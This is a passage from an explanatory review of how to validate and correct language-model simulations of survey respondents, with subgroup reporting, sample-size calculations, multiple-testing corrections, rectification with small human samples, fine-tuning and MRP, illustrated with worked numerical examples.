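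The topic also matters, as Ratto found across ten surveys. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, every result for happiness and political ideology showed compression, and exaggeration appeared only for religious attendance and social trust. It is unclear why. Chen and colleagues found exaggeration on nearly every World Values Survey question they tested, using profiles that did not include party or ideology, while da Silva and colleagues mostly found compression in data from the same survey project. The two studies used different questions, models and measures, and we can't tell from comparing them which of these caused the disagreement. Until a study varies them one at a time, researchers can't know in advance whether to widen or narrow a model's group differences on a new question.

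## Validating and reporting results group by group

Suppose a model's estimate of support for a policy is 1.5 points too high for 88% of people and 11 points too low for the other 12%. The overall error is the sum of the groups' errors, each weighted by the group's share of the population:

overall error = (0.88 × 1.5) + (0.12 × −11) = 1.32 − 1.32 = 0

The model looks perfect on the overall survey result, but it is badly wrong about a group that includes one person in eight. This problem, called aggregate masking, arises when errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average absolute error is 2.6 points, which still looks small because few people belong to the group with the large error.

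Kutzner and colleagues suggest that masking may be common because a model can learn overall results from published polls without learning how groups within the population differ. Such a model would be most accurate on the overall result, which researchers check most often. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found signs of such memorization. Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as 345 random interviews on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, whose results are widely cited, but only as accurate as 13 to 79 interviews on six other survey programs.

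### Where reporting by group comes from

Researchers who test other kinds of software met this problem earlier. Kutzner and colleagues trace disaggregated evaluation, the practice of reporting results separately by group, to audits such as *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender were less accurate for some combinations of gender and skin type than for others. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and report its performance for different groups. Other researchers began to train models to do well on the group for which they perform worst, instead of on average.

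Checking one attribute at a time can also mask errors. For example, a model's estimates might be 10 points too high for young women and older men, and 10 points too low for young men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, the errors average out to zero for women, men, young people and older people, even though the estimate for each of the four groups is wrong. In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues named this kind of failure "fairness gerrymandering" and proposed methods for auditing combinations of attributes.

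### Six things to compare

Kutzner and colleagues adapted these ideas to synthetic respondents in September 2026. Four of the seven researchers founded or work for Artificial Societies, a company that sells such simulations, and the company paid for the other three's time. They disclose this and ask that every validation study do the same. Their paper contains no new data, so the framework is an untested proposal.

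The framework lists six comparisons between synthetic respondents and real people, and asks for each one within every relevant subgroup.

| Comparison | What to compare within the subgroup |
|---|---|
| Location | The average answer, or the share who choose an option |
| Spread | How much members disagree with each other |
| Response process | How answers change when a question is repeated, reworded or moved |
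| Structure | How answers to different questions are related |
| Experimental effects | How far a change, such as a new message, shifts the answers |
| Behavior | What the model predicts people will do, and what they did |

A model can fail some of these comparisons by being too consistent. In a classic survey experiment, the correlation between people's satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it was about 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question came first. If synthetic respondents produced the same correlation in both orders, a researcher using them to test question order would wrongly conclude that it does not matter.

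*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, made many of these comparisons. It tested nine models against 20 sources of human data. When a questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often, and one of them, Gemma, did so 99% of the time. When a question was reworded without changing its meaning, people's answers agreed about 85% of the time, while eight models' answers always agreed.

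A model that did well on one comparison could do poorly on another. On one personality questionnaire, Qwen came closer to the human response distributions than any other model, though its average total variation distance was still 0.38. On another, it endorsed opposite statements about the same person 24% of the time, compared with 8% for people. In an experiment that varied who was said to be making a policy argument, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.52 points on an 11-point scale. The models' estimates of these changes were off by an average of 0.23 to 1.10 points, depending on the model, so for several models the error was as large as the effect. These results describe whole samples, so they don't show which subgroups the models got wrong.

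Kutzner and colleagues treat behavior as the main test, because people who commission synthetic research often want to know what the public will do. Their example is an electricity supplier considering cheaper overnight rates for charging electric cars. A proper test would compare the model's predictions with meter readings, not with what customers say they would do. Some households will miss out because they haven't heard of the offer or don't understand it. Models trained to be helpful are poor at imitating people who lack knowledge or ability, so they may overestimate uptake most in the groups where these obstacles are most common.

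As far as Kutzner and colleagues know, researchers have tested synthetic respondents against behavior only in laboratory tasks and economic games. The behavior test does not apply to a study that only estimates opinions, unless someone uses the result to forecast actions.

### What each use requires

The framework asks for more evidence when more depends on the estimates:

- **Exploratory use**, such as checking the wording of questions, requires a human-like location, spread and response process in each relevant subgroup. Researchers must name any subgroup for which they could not make the comparison.
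- **Substitutive use**, in which synthetic respondents replace people in a comparison between groups or conditions, also requires a matching structure, evidence from known experiments, and some human answers for calibrating or correcting the estimates.
- **Predictive use**, and any use that divides resources between groups, requires evidence on the behavior of each relevant subgroup.

The requirement for exploratory use seems too strict for a pilot meant only to find confusing wording, because surveying every subgroup first could cost more than the pilot saves. For predictive use, the model must do at least as well as simple baselines. This requirement may be too loose, because a model can beat a weak baseline and still be too inaccurate for the decision.

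The framework ends with a checklist of 12 items to report. The researchers consider three the minimum: the target and intended use, the comparisons that the study claims to pass, and the results for each subgroup. Other items include the number of real people in each subgroup, the exact prompts, the model's version, and the ratio of simulated to real variance within each subgroup. Subgroups with too few people for a comparison must stay in the table and be marked as too small.

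The paper also makes testable predictions. One is that overall accuracy will overstate accuracy for the worst subgroup, and by a wider margin where training text is scarcer. The overstatement itself nearly follows from arithmetic, since the overall error can't be larger than the worst subgroup's error. The link to scarce text could be false, and testing it would help settle how much that scarcity contributes to the errors.

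### Choosing subgroups and a tolerance in advance

Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups based on the decision the estimates will inform, before looking at any simulated answers. For the electricity supplier, the most useful division is probably between households that can charge a car at home and those that can't, because the second group may be unable to respond to a cheaper rate. Dividing households by age or race would be less useful. Choosing in advance also stops researchers from reporting only the groups on which the model did well.

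A list of difficult groups from an earlier study is a poor substitute for a new audit. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports that studies differ on which groups are hardest to simulate. In its own results, errors on vaccine safety were linked to political party, while in another study it describes, accuracy fell with age, most clearly in Chile. It concludes that each audit must be specific to the model, question and population.

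The list should include combinations of the two or three attributes that matter most to the decision, if enough people belong to each combination. A wider search for unexpected failures is still worthwhile, but its results are tentative until the researcher confirms them with new data.

The next step is to set a tolerance, the largest error acceptable for the decision. Suppose a city will go ahead with a plan if at least half of the affected residents support it, and a model estimates their support at 62%. An overestimate of up to 12 points would not change the decision, but a larger one would. Chidichimo and colleagues deliberately set no universal pass mark because the acceptable error depends on the use, but they ask anyone who claims that simulated and human answers are equivalent to set a tolerance beforehand.

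Researchers should also decide which baselines the model must beat. Kutzner and colleagues suggest predictions from demographic data alone and predictions from the same model with no information about the group. The survey average is also hard to beat, as Ratto's results showed. Claims about individuals need their own baselines. Chen and colleagues found that models at best tied with simple statistical methods when predicting one person's answer, although they reproduced the response distributions of groups much better.

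The test questions should resemble the ones the researcher plans to ask the model, and their results should be too recent to appear in its training text. Accuracy can vary greatly within one set of questions. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. A model's average accuracy over many questions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on one important question. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers have to repeat the validation when the version changes.

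### How many people a check needs

To show that a model's error for a group is within the tolerance, the whole confidence interval around the observed error must fit inside it. For a group that is evenly divided on a question, a 90% interval requires approximately:

people needed = 0.25 × (1.645 ÷ (tolerance − size of observed error))²

With a tolerance of 5 points and an observed error of zero, the formula gives 0.25 × (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 271 people. If the observed error is 2 points, only 3 points remain for sampling error, and the number rises to about 750. With an observed error of 4 points, it is nearly 6,800.

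Even 271 respondents is a low estimate. Because of sampling error, a perfect model would need about 860 respondents to have an 80% chance of passing. The formula also assumes a simple random sample and a model estimate with no randomness. Polls weight their respondents to match the population, which usually makes the results less precise. Pew's 2025 reference survey, one of the best-known in the United States, included 512 Black adults. Their results have a margin of error of 6 points at 95% confidence, about the same as a simple random sample of 267, which is just short of the 271 needed.

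A sample of 30 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points at 90% confidence. Kutzner and colleagues say that a sample this small cannot support a strong claim in either direction. That is slightly too pessimistic, because if a model's estimate differed from the sample result by 30 points, its true error would probably be at least 15.

Chidichimo and colleagues also set a minimum of 30 for calculating most of their scores. In one of their datasets, only 1 of 400 combinations of question and subgroup qualified for a check, and in another none did.

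A common mistake is to accept a model because its estimate does not differ significantly from the survey result. In an evenly divided group of 30 people, even a 17-point error would not be significant at the usual 5% level, and the fewer people a researcher surveys, the more easily the model passes. Requiring the confidence interval for the model's error to fit within a preset tolerance has the opposite effect, because small samples produce wide intervals.

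Some claims need still larger samples. Showing that an estimated difference between two groups is within 5 points of the real one takes about 540 people in each group, because the samples from both groups contribute sampling error. The spread of answers within a group is also hard to measure with a small sample. If answers follow a bell curve, the variance among 30 people can easily be 40% below or almost 50% above the group's true variance.

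Researchers who can't reach these numbers can recruit extra members of the group, combine several rounds of a survey, or accept a wider tolerance. A tolerance of 10 points requires only 68 people if the observed error is zero. Researchers can also average the model's error over many questions, which gives a more precise figure but less information about any one question.

### Testing many subgroups at once

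Rennard and Xypolopoulos defined 1,791 groups using one, two or three characteristics. Even if a model were perfectly accurate for all of them, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 90 by chance. Because many of the groups overlap, these false flags would tend to cluster and might look like a real pattern. For example, a sample with too many unusual Black Republicans could also produce false flags for Black Republican women and older Black Republicans.

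The simplest remedy is to test fewer groups. With 12 chosen in advance, a researcher should expect 0.6 false flags. Another is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%. But with 1,791 tests, an observed error must then be more than twice as large as before to be flagged. For an evenly divided group of 100, the threshold rises from about 10 points to 21, so the researcher would miss many serious errors. A less strict method limits the expected share of flags that are false, which suits a first search better.

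Rahul and colleagues developed a method for finding combined effects of two identities that aims to keep the chance of any false flag at 5%. On the artificial data where the usual rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs, theirs wrongly flagged an average of 0.09, and it found 84% of the effects that the researchers planted. But when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire's scale, the method produced a false flag in 20% of the datasets. Researchers should therefore test their error control on data that look like real survey answers.

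A claim that every group is within the tolerance needs no such correction, because it can be made only if every group passes its own test.

The largest of many noisy errors also tends to overstate the largest true error. Suppose a researcher tests a perfect model on 20 separate groups of 100 people, each evenly divided. Although every true error is zero, each observed error has a standard error of 5 points, and the largest of the 20 will be about 11 points on average. Reporting that figure as the worst-group error would make the model look much worse than it is.

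One solution is to split the respondents in each group at random, using one half to find the group with the largest error and the other half to measure that error. The search doesn't inflate the second figure, but that figure uses half as many people. It can also understate the largest true error if the researcher picked the wrong group by chance. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a similar safeguard, repeating their main results on separate halves of their surveys. If a sample is too small to split, researchers can report a wider interval that allows for the number of groups they searched.

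### An example of a subgroup report

The figures in this example are invented. A city wants to use a model to estimate what residents think of future changes to its bus service. It has a survey on last year's proposal, which would have replaced a regular route with rides booked through a phone app, so it tests the model on that question. Before running the model, it chooses five groups and sets a tolerance of 10 points. The errors are in percentage points, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

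| Group | People surveyed | In favor (survey) | In favor (model) | Model's error | Survey average's error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 1,200 | 55% | 57% | +2 (−1 to +4) | – | Within tolerance |
| Have a car | 800 | 62% | 57% | −5 (−8 to −2) | −7 | Within tolerance |
| No car | 400 | 41% | 56% | +15 (+11 to +19) | +14 | Outside tolerance |
| Aged 65 or over | 220 | 44% | 49% | +5 (−1 to +11) | +11 | Unclear |
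| Aged 65 or over, no car | 90 | 30% | 51% | +21 (+13 to +29) | +25 | Outside tolerance |
| Blind or low vision | 14 | Too few to report | 58% | Unknown | – | Not validated |

The overall error is 2 points, but the model was wrong about residents without a car, who depend most on the bus. It estimated that most of them supported the proposal, when most did not. Its estimate for this group was no more accurate than the survey average. The worst-group error is 21 points, for older residents without a car. Adjusting for the selection of this error as the largest of four widens its interval to between 10 and 32 points, which is still just outside the tolerance.

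For residents aged 65 or over, the observed error is acceptable, but the interval extends slightly beyond 10 points. The result is therefore "unclear", which is a reason to collect more data and should not be treated as a narrow pass. If the error stayed at 5 points, a survey of about 270 older residents would settle the question.

"Not validated" means the city has no useful evidence about the model's error for residents who are blind or have low vision, because with 14 people the margin would be about 22 points. The city should not publish 58% as a finding about them or assume the error is close to the 2 points for all residents. Leaving the row out would be worse, because readers would not learn that the city had failed to check the estimate for people who may find an app-based service hard to use.

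The city would also report the prompts, the model's version, the dates and who ran the test. It would state that the survey measured opinions, not bus use. Checking the spread of answers separately would add nothing, because on a yes-or-no question the share in favor determines how divided the group is.

### Checks that need few human answers

A full survey of every subgroup is expensive, so Neumann and colleagues designed two cheaper checks to decide whether a model is worth validating. They applied the checks to nine models that imitated men and women rating how harmful false or disputed claims might be to particular groups. Fact-checkers could use such ratings to decide which claims to examine first.

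One check tests logical consistency. If the model's average rating is 2 out of 6 for men and 4 for women, its rating for people in general should lie between 2 and 4, because any mix of those men and women would average within that range. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women across all claims on a topic. Suppose the ratings for men and women are 2 and 4 on each of two claims. An overall rating of 2.5 on one claim implies that 75% of the population are men, while 3.5 on the other implies 25%, so the ratings fail the stricter check.

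The models did badly. Of 96 combinations of model, divisive topic and way of asking for the average opinion, only 12 gave results compatible with the average falling between the ratings for men and women on at least 80% of claims. Only 19 gave results compatible with a single fixed mix of men and women.

Some of these failures may be trivial. If a model's ratings are 3.0 for men and 3.1 for women, an overall rating of 3.2 fails the basic check by only 0.1. Most of the newer models understated gender differences on divisive topics, which would put their ratings for men and women very close together. Allowing small deviations in the check would better separate serious contradictions from minor ones.

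The other check compares the model's estimates with what experts expect. Men and women should agree about claims such as "A circle is round", and the researchers expected them to differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. The GPT-3.5 versions showed differences even on the obvious claims, while GPT-4 and Mistral showed no significant difference on abortion. These results helped predict the errors that about 1,600 human ratings later revealed. Models with large differences on the clear-cut claims tended to exaggerate differences in general, and models with small ones tended to understate them.

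A model can pass the expectation check and still be inconsistent. When Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on human ratings of 40 claims, it met all the expectations but scored 19% on the basic consistency check, compared with 44% for ordinary persona prompts.

These checks can reveal that a model is unsuitable, but they can't show that its estimates are accurate. A model could give consistent answers that are all 20 points too high. It could also match expected differences by following the labels in the prompt, as the regrouping test showed. In the expectation check, experts from outside a marginalized group may expect a stereotype and approve a model that repeats it. Asking members of the group what they expect would reduce this risk, though Neumann and colleagues did not test this. Their main experiments covered only men and women, so they don't show how well the checks work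 for small or marginalized groups.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* proposes a test based on human answers to the organization's international surveys about AI. The model receives a group's demographic profile and its real response distributions on earlier questions, then predicts the group's distribution on a question it has not seen. For example, given how young urban women in the United States feel about emotional bonds with pets and fictional characters, it might predict how they feel about bonds with chatbots. The score measures how close the prediction is to the real distribution. The project plans to check whether models predict equally well for different populations.

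This is a better test of accuracy than the low-cost checks, but it works only for groups that someone has already surveyed. A survey of several thousand people worldwide will include few members of a group as narrow as young urban women in one country, so sampling error could dominate many of the scores. The project calls the framework a pilot, and its announcement includes no results. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that there is no shared standard for what counts as "representative enough". The framework can measure the error for each group, but officials would still have to decide how much error is acceptable.

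### When no human benchmark exists

For some groups, there are no human answers to compare with the model's. Kutzner and colleagues acknowledge that much of the appeal of synthetic respondents is in reaching these groups, to which their framework can't be fully applied. They say that conclusions drawn from the whole population can't be applied to a subgroup that lacks the required evidence. Estimates for that subgroup should remain marked "not validated", however well the model does elsewhere.

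Agreement between several models can't replace a comparison with human answers. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that when the best model missed an overall result by more than 5 points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so they share many of the same errors.

Results from another population are not a safe substitute either. The best model in that study was as accurate as 49 interviews on new polls, mostly from the United States and Western Europe. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and another set of international questions, the best model was only as accurate as 13 to 17 interviews. A researcher who validated a model on Americans could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy for people in countries that online text covers less well.

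Without a benchmark, researchers can still use a model to suggest questions or possible objections to raise with the group. They can also run the consistency check and reject a model that fails it badly. But the estimates should not determine how a government divides money between groups, or whether it consults one of them.

It is usually better to collect some human answers, because even thirty interviews could expose a very large error. If researchers can afford only a small sample, Kutzner and colleagues recommend using it to correct the model's estimates statistically instead of retraining the model.

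## Correcting group estimates with human answers

Thirty or fifty interviews are too few to show that a model is accurate for a group. They can still improve its estimate by showing roughly how far off the model is and in which direction, which extra synthetic respondents can't do.

### Why more synthetic respondents don't help

An estimate from synthetic respondents contains two kinds of error. Random error comes from chance variation in the model's answers, while bias is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of answers. On average:

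squared error = (variance of one answer ÷ number of synthetic respondents) + bias²

Adding synthetic respondents reduces only the first term, sampling error. Suppose 30% of a group support a policy, but the model answers "support" 45% of the time. The typical error is about 16 points with 100 synthetic respondents and 15 points with 10,000. When Verasight increased its strongest system from 500 to 5,000 synthetic respondents, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Errors within groups stayed at about 7.5 points for racial groups and 11 for party groups.

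A larger synthetic sample also makes a biased estimate look more certain. In an example from *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, the true share is 45% and the model's is 50%. A 95% confidence interval calculated from 100 synthetic answers contains the true share 81% of the time, but one calculated from 1,000 answers contains it only 11% of the time.

Matching the synthetic sample to the population doesn't remove this bias. The same review gives an example with two equally large groups in which 30% and 70% favor something, so the overall share is 50%. The model estimates 40% and 80% for the groups, but 70% of its synthetic respondents come from the first group, so its overall estimate is 52%. Weighting the groups equally raises the estimate to 60%. The 52% estimate was close only because having too many respondents from the first group nearly offset the model's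 overestimates for both groups.

### How rectification works

Rectification corrects a model's estimate by its measured error on a small human sample. A common version is called prediction-powered inference. For a single subgroup, it has three steps:

1. Collect the profiles of many members of the group, for example from census records. Have the model predict each person's answer, and average the predictions.
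2. Put the question to a small random sample of real members, and have the model predict their answers too.
3. Calculate the average gap between the human answers and the predictions in that sample, and add it to the average from the first step.

corrected estimate = model's average over many profiles + average of (human answer − model's prediction) in the sample

Suppose the model predicts 45% support across thousands of profiles. For 50 people who were interviewed, it predicts 46% support, but the real figure is 32%. The model overestimates support among these people by an average of 14 points, so the corrected estimate is 45 − 14 = 31%.

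The correction removes the model's bias because it adds the model's average for the whole group and subtracts its average for a random sample of that group. If the model is 15 points too high for the group, it will also be about 15 points too high for the sample, so the two errors cancel and leave the average of the human answers, apart from random error.

The argument depends on random sampling from the group. If all 50 people came from one online forum, the correction would measure the model's error for that forum's users. Researchers can adjust for known differences, such as age, but they must then assume that forum users and other group members of the same age give similar answers. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested correction with human samples that contained too many conservatives, men or highly educated people. Success with such samples depends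 on whether the measured error also applies to the people they underrepresent.

### What a model adds to 50 interviews

The 50 people would give an unbiased estimate without any model, so the model is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. If the true share is 30%, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) for the human answers alone is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 points

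Rectification can reduce this if the model predicts which members of the group will say yes. The best version multiplies the predictions by a weight, so that poor predictions count for less. With many profiles and the best weight, the result depends on the correlation between the model's predictions and the members' real answers, written r:

equivalent number of people = people interviewed ÷ (1 − r²)

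| Correlation within the group | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 points | 50 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 points | 52 |
| 0.4 | 5.9 points | 60 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 points | 78 |

The gain is therefore smallest for groups whose members' answers the model predicts worst. If a model predicts the same answer for every member, the corrected estimate is just the average of the 50 human answers. Flattening and label-following both make such uniform predictions more likely. A high correlation between predicted and human answers across the whole population doesn't guarantee a gain within each group, because part of it may come from differences between groups, which don't help predict how members of the same group differ.

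If the predictions vary as much as the human answers do, using them at full weight improves precision only when their correlation with those answers is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, full weight would make 50 interviews only as precise as 31 interviews without predictions. Researchers usually have to estimate the best weight from the same small sample, which reduces precision about as much as losing one of the 50 interviews. At a correlation of 0.2, that loss is half of what the best weight gains.

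Measured gains are small. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied rectification to 83 questions from two large US surveys, using about three million census records as profiles. The best language models improved the precision of whole-population averages by less than 3%, equivalent to adding fewer than 30 people to a survey of 1,000. Ordinary statistical models trained on human answers improved precision by 7% to 12%.

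Language models had an advantage on new questions. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 human answers. Wei and Zhu did not measure the gains for each group separately.

### Why one correction for everyone can fail a minority

A researcher with only a few interviews per group may be tempted to measure the model's error on the whole population and apply that correction to everyone. The error that remains for a group is then:

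remaining error = model's error for the group − model's average error for everyone

Suppose the model's estimates are 5 points too high for the majority, who are 90% of people, and 10 points too low for the minority, who are the other 10%. On average the estimates are 3.5 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 3.5 from each one. The majority's error shrinks to 1.5 points, while the minority's grows to 13.5. The overall estimate is now right, which makes the problem easy to miss.

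### A test with 100 human answers

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested rectification on two US surveys. One asked people what they had eaten in the past day, and the researchers converted the answers to calories. The other was from Pew's panel, and they used two of its questions, one comparing people's standard of living with their parents' and one about the Supreme Court. They generated answers with language models in four ways, two using prompts and two using fine-tuning (further training of a model on new data). They then corrected the averages with the answers of 100 people.

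Bias here is the distance from the true average, as a percentage of that average. According to the paper's summary, synthesis alone leaves a bias of 24% to 86%, and rectification brings it below 5%. But the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model, and the four language-model methods had average biases of 35% to 86%. After correction with a tuned weight, the averages ranged from 2.8% to 5.4%, so one method was still slightly above 5%.

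Most of this improvement came from the 100 people's answers. The tuned weights on the model's predictions averaged about 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question, so the corrected estimates were mostly averages of human answers. Adding the predictions raised precision by an average of 1% to 7% across the three questions, and by as much as 14% for one method on the diet survey. When the researchers used the predictions at full weight, precision fell by 32% to 43% on average.

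Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its output. Bias was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. Using more answers for fine-tuning increased both the bias and the gain in precision, but even the largest precision gains were only about 1% to 2%. They advise reserving 60% to 80% of the answers for correction, but they tested this only on the diet survey and present the percentages as rough guidance.

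The people whose answers are used to correct a model must not be the same people it was fine-tuned on. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, showed why using a South Korean survey about true and false claims on COVID-19. They fine-tuned a model on 74 people and then tried to correct it with the same 74. A model that has memorized those answers appears to make almost no errors on them, so the correction barely changes its estimates. On a four-point scale of how accurate the claims seemed, one such model gave the false claims an average rating of 1.57. The correction moved this only to 1.58, although the real average was 2.04.

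Correction can also make a good estimate worse. When Choi and colleagues corrected the estimates from four prompting methods, all four ended at 2.11 or 2.12 for the false claims. The worst estimate rose from 1.77, which brought it closer to the real average, but another rose from 2.01, which moved it further away. The 74 people's average was probably slightly too high, and the correction carried that sampling error into the estimates.

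### Did the correction help every group?

Krsteski and colleagues report a breakdown by subgroup only for the diet survey. They calculated a single correction from the 100 people's answers and shifted everyone's simulated answers by that amount.

| Group | Bias before correction | Bias after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Men | 13.9% | 8.7% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 7.9% | 4.4% |
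| Non-Hispanic Black | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Mexican American | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Income $35,000 to $44,999 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Income $100,000 and over | 8.3% | 5.5% |

The correction improved estimates for six of the seven groups, including both racial and ethnic minorities, but made women's estimates worse. Three groups then had errors above 5%, so the paper's claim that 100 answers can bring subgroups within 5% does not hold for all of them. The results also concern calories, not opinions. The researchers did not test a separate correction for each group, which would have required more interviews. They warn that correcting a model with a sparse or unrepresentative human sample could move its estimates toward the majority and leave minorities misestimated.

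### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Rectification changes only the final average, so the individual simulated answers stay as biased as before. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which can then answer follow-up questions.

Fine-tuning can restore the variety of answers within a group. After Skobelev and colleagues trained their four models on about 3,000 human answers, the typical variety was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. With fewer answers, the model that started closest to the human level became less varied before it recovered.

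Results on new questions are mixed. One of the models in the study by Krsteski and colleagues was trained on more than 3,000 Pew questions, with answers from 22 subgroups. Its bias on the diet survey was 181%, compared with 88% for a prompt that listed the person's demographics. The change of format probably explains part of this, because the model was trained to choose among fixed options and the diet survey required a list of foods. But its bias on the two Pew questions, 45% and 33%, was also no better overall than the prompt's 48% and 31%.

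By contrast, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one Pew topic at a time improved the match with human answers on nearly all the others. This study covered many more questions, so it is better evidence about transfer within Pew's surveys. It doesn't show that the benefit extends to other kinds of survey.

A fine-tuned model can also be accurate overall but inaccurate for a particular group. Choi and colleagues checked whether their best model reproduced the links between people's characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.85 for everyone, 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69 and 0.40 for conservatives. The test included 215 conservatives, so the model's true score for them could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.65.

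Fine-tuning may still be a good use of an unrepresentative sample. In *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), small models fine-tuned on biased samples, such as one made up only of students, predicted votes more accurately than GPT-4o did without fine-tuning. This advantage faded when only 2% of participants were available for fine-tuning.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) proposes training a model on how answers change from one group to another, which is closer to what estimating minority views requires. Choi and colleagues report that this method required 53% to 69% less human data.

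### Learning from many model answers

Outsiders can't freely retrain many commercial models. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) leave the model unchanged and train a small separate program to correct its answers. To predict the public's average answer to a question, they had GPT-4o answer it as 50 different personas. They trained the program on real averages from other questions. Its input was the question's text and all 50 answers, which preserve information that an average would lose, such as whether the personas split into two camps.

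The method cut the error in the public's average answer by 44% to 58% on three datasets. For individuals, it cut the error by between 24%, on a set of US surveys, and 71%, on school mathematics questions. The language model's answers contributed little to the 71% cut, because a version of the program that received no model answers did almost as well. Jiang and Liu measured the error for whole populations and individuals, not demographic groups. To correct estimates for a minority, the program would need to learn from that minority's real answers to many earlier questions.

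### Changing how a model represents identity

Another approach adjusts a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first had open models answer questions as people with different characteristics, such as being married or single. For each characteristic, they calculated how the activations differed from the average. They then added these differences and some random noise to the activations while the model answered survey questions.

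They tested this on the World Values Survey with four models and 100 simulated people. The distance from the human answers, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell to 0.40 to 0.58, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for the best competing method. Much of the improvement came from the noise. Without it, the distance for one model rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

The results are broken down by topic, not by group, so they don't show whether minorities benefited. They may not have, because the activations come from the model's own portrayal of each identity. If that portrayal is a stereotype, adding it again may strengthen the stereotype. Random noise makes answers more varied, but it can't supply opinions the model never learned.

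### Training for the worst group

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average loss, which a small group barely affects. Worst-group training instead minimizes the highest group loss, so each step concentrates on the group the model currently predicts worst. This can stop a model from improving its average by predicting a minority less accurately. But if a group supplied only a few dozen answers, the model may memorize them without learning anything that applies to other members.

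The method can also concentrate on the wrong group. If a group is divided 50–50, even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.69, because nobody can tell which way each member will answer. If another group is divided 90–10 and the model predicts 70–30, the loss is only 0.44. Training would focus on the first group, even though its prediction can't be improved. To avoid this, researchers can compare each group's loss with the lowest loss possible for that group.

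Krsteski et al. and Choi et al. used ordinary training, so their results don't show whether worst-group training would have improved the estimates for women in the diet survey or conservatives in South Korea.

### Interviewing more members of small groups

Oversampling means interviewing members of a group in greater proportion than their share of the population. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the public. If the pollster instead interviews 200 members of the group and 800 other people, the group's standard error at 30% support falls from 6.5 points to 3.2. Rectification with a correlation of 0.4 would reduce the error only as much as interviewing about 10 more members beyond the original 50.

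Results for everyone else become slightly less precise, with standard errors about 9% larger. To describe the whole public, the pollster must weight the group back down to 5%, which leaves the survey about as precise as an ordinary one of 880 people.

The main obstacle to oversampling is finding members of the group. Without a membership list, a pollster has to contact at least 20 people on average to find one from a group that makes up 5% of the public. Extra interviews also don't fix biased recruiting. However, oversampling works no matter how poorly a model estimates the group's views, and researchers can use the same interviews to correct or train a model.

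### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Pollsters had a method for estimating opinion in small groups long before language models. Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, uses answers from everyone in a survey to improve the estimate for each group:

1. Divide the population into narrow types of people, for example by race, age and education.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the survey answer from these characteristics.
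3. For each type, combine the answers of its own respondents with the model's prediction. The fewer respondents a type has, the more the prediction counts. This is called partial pooling.
4. Look up how many people of each type live in the population, and use those numbers to average the estimates into a figure for the group.

For partial pooling, the weight on a type's own answers is approximately:

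weight = n ÷ (n + variance within types ÷ variance between types)

Here n is the number of respondents of that type, and the variance between types measures how far types typically depart from the model's predictions. Suppose the ratio of the two variances is 25, 70% of a type's respondents favor a policy, and the model's prediction is 50%. The estimate is then about 56% with 10 respondents and 66% with 100.

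Step 4 combines these estimates into one for the whole group. If 60% of the group are under 50 and their estimated support is 40%, and estimated support among the rest is 55%, the group's estimate is 46%.

Partial pooling reduces random error but introduces some bias, since it pulls unusual groups toward what their characteristics would predict. A minority with distinctive views could therefore look more conventional than it is. This is less of a problem for people who belong to two groups if the effects of the two identities are mostly additive, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos found in Pew's data.

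MRP also requires the number of people with each combination of characteristics. A census table may give the number of Black residents and the number of graduates in an area but not the number of Black graduates. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, notes that these joint counts are often unavailable and proposes reporting the full range of estimates that the available totals allow.

### Comparing MRP with synthetic respondents

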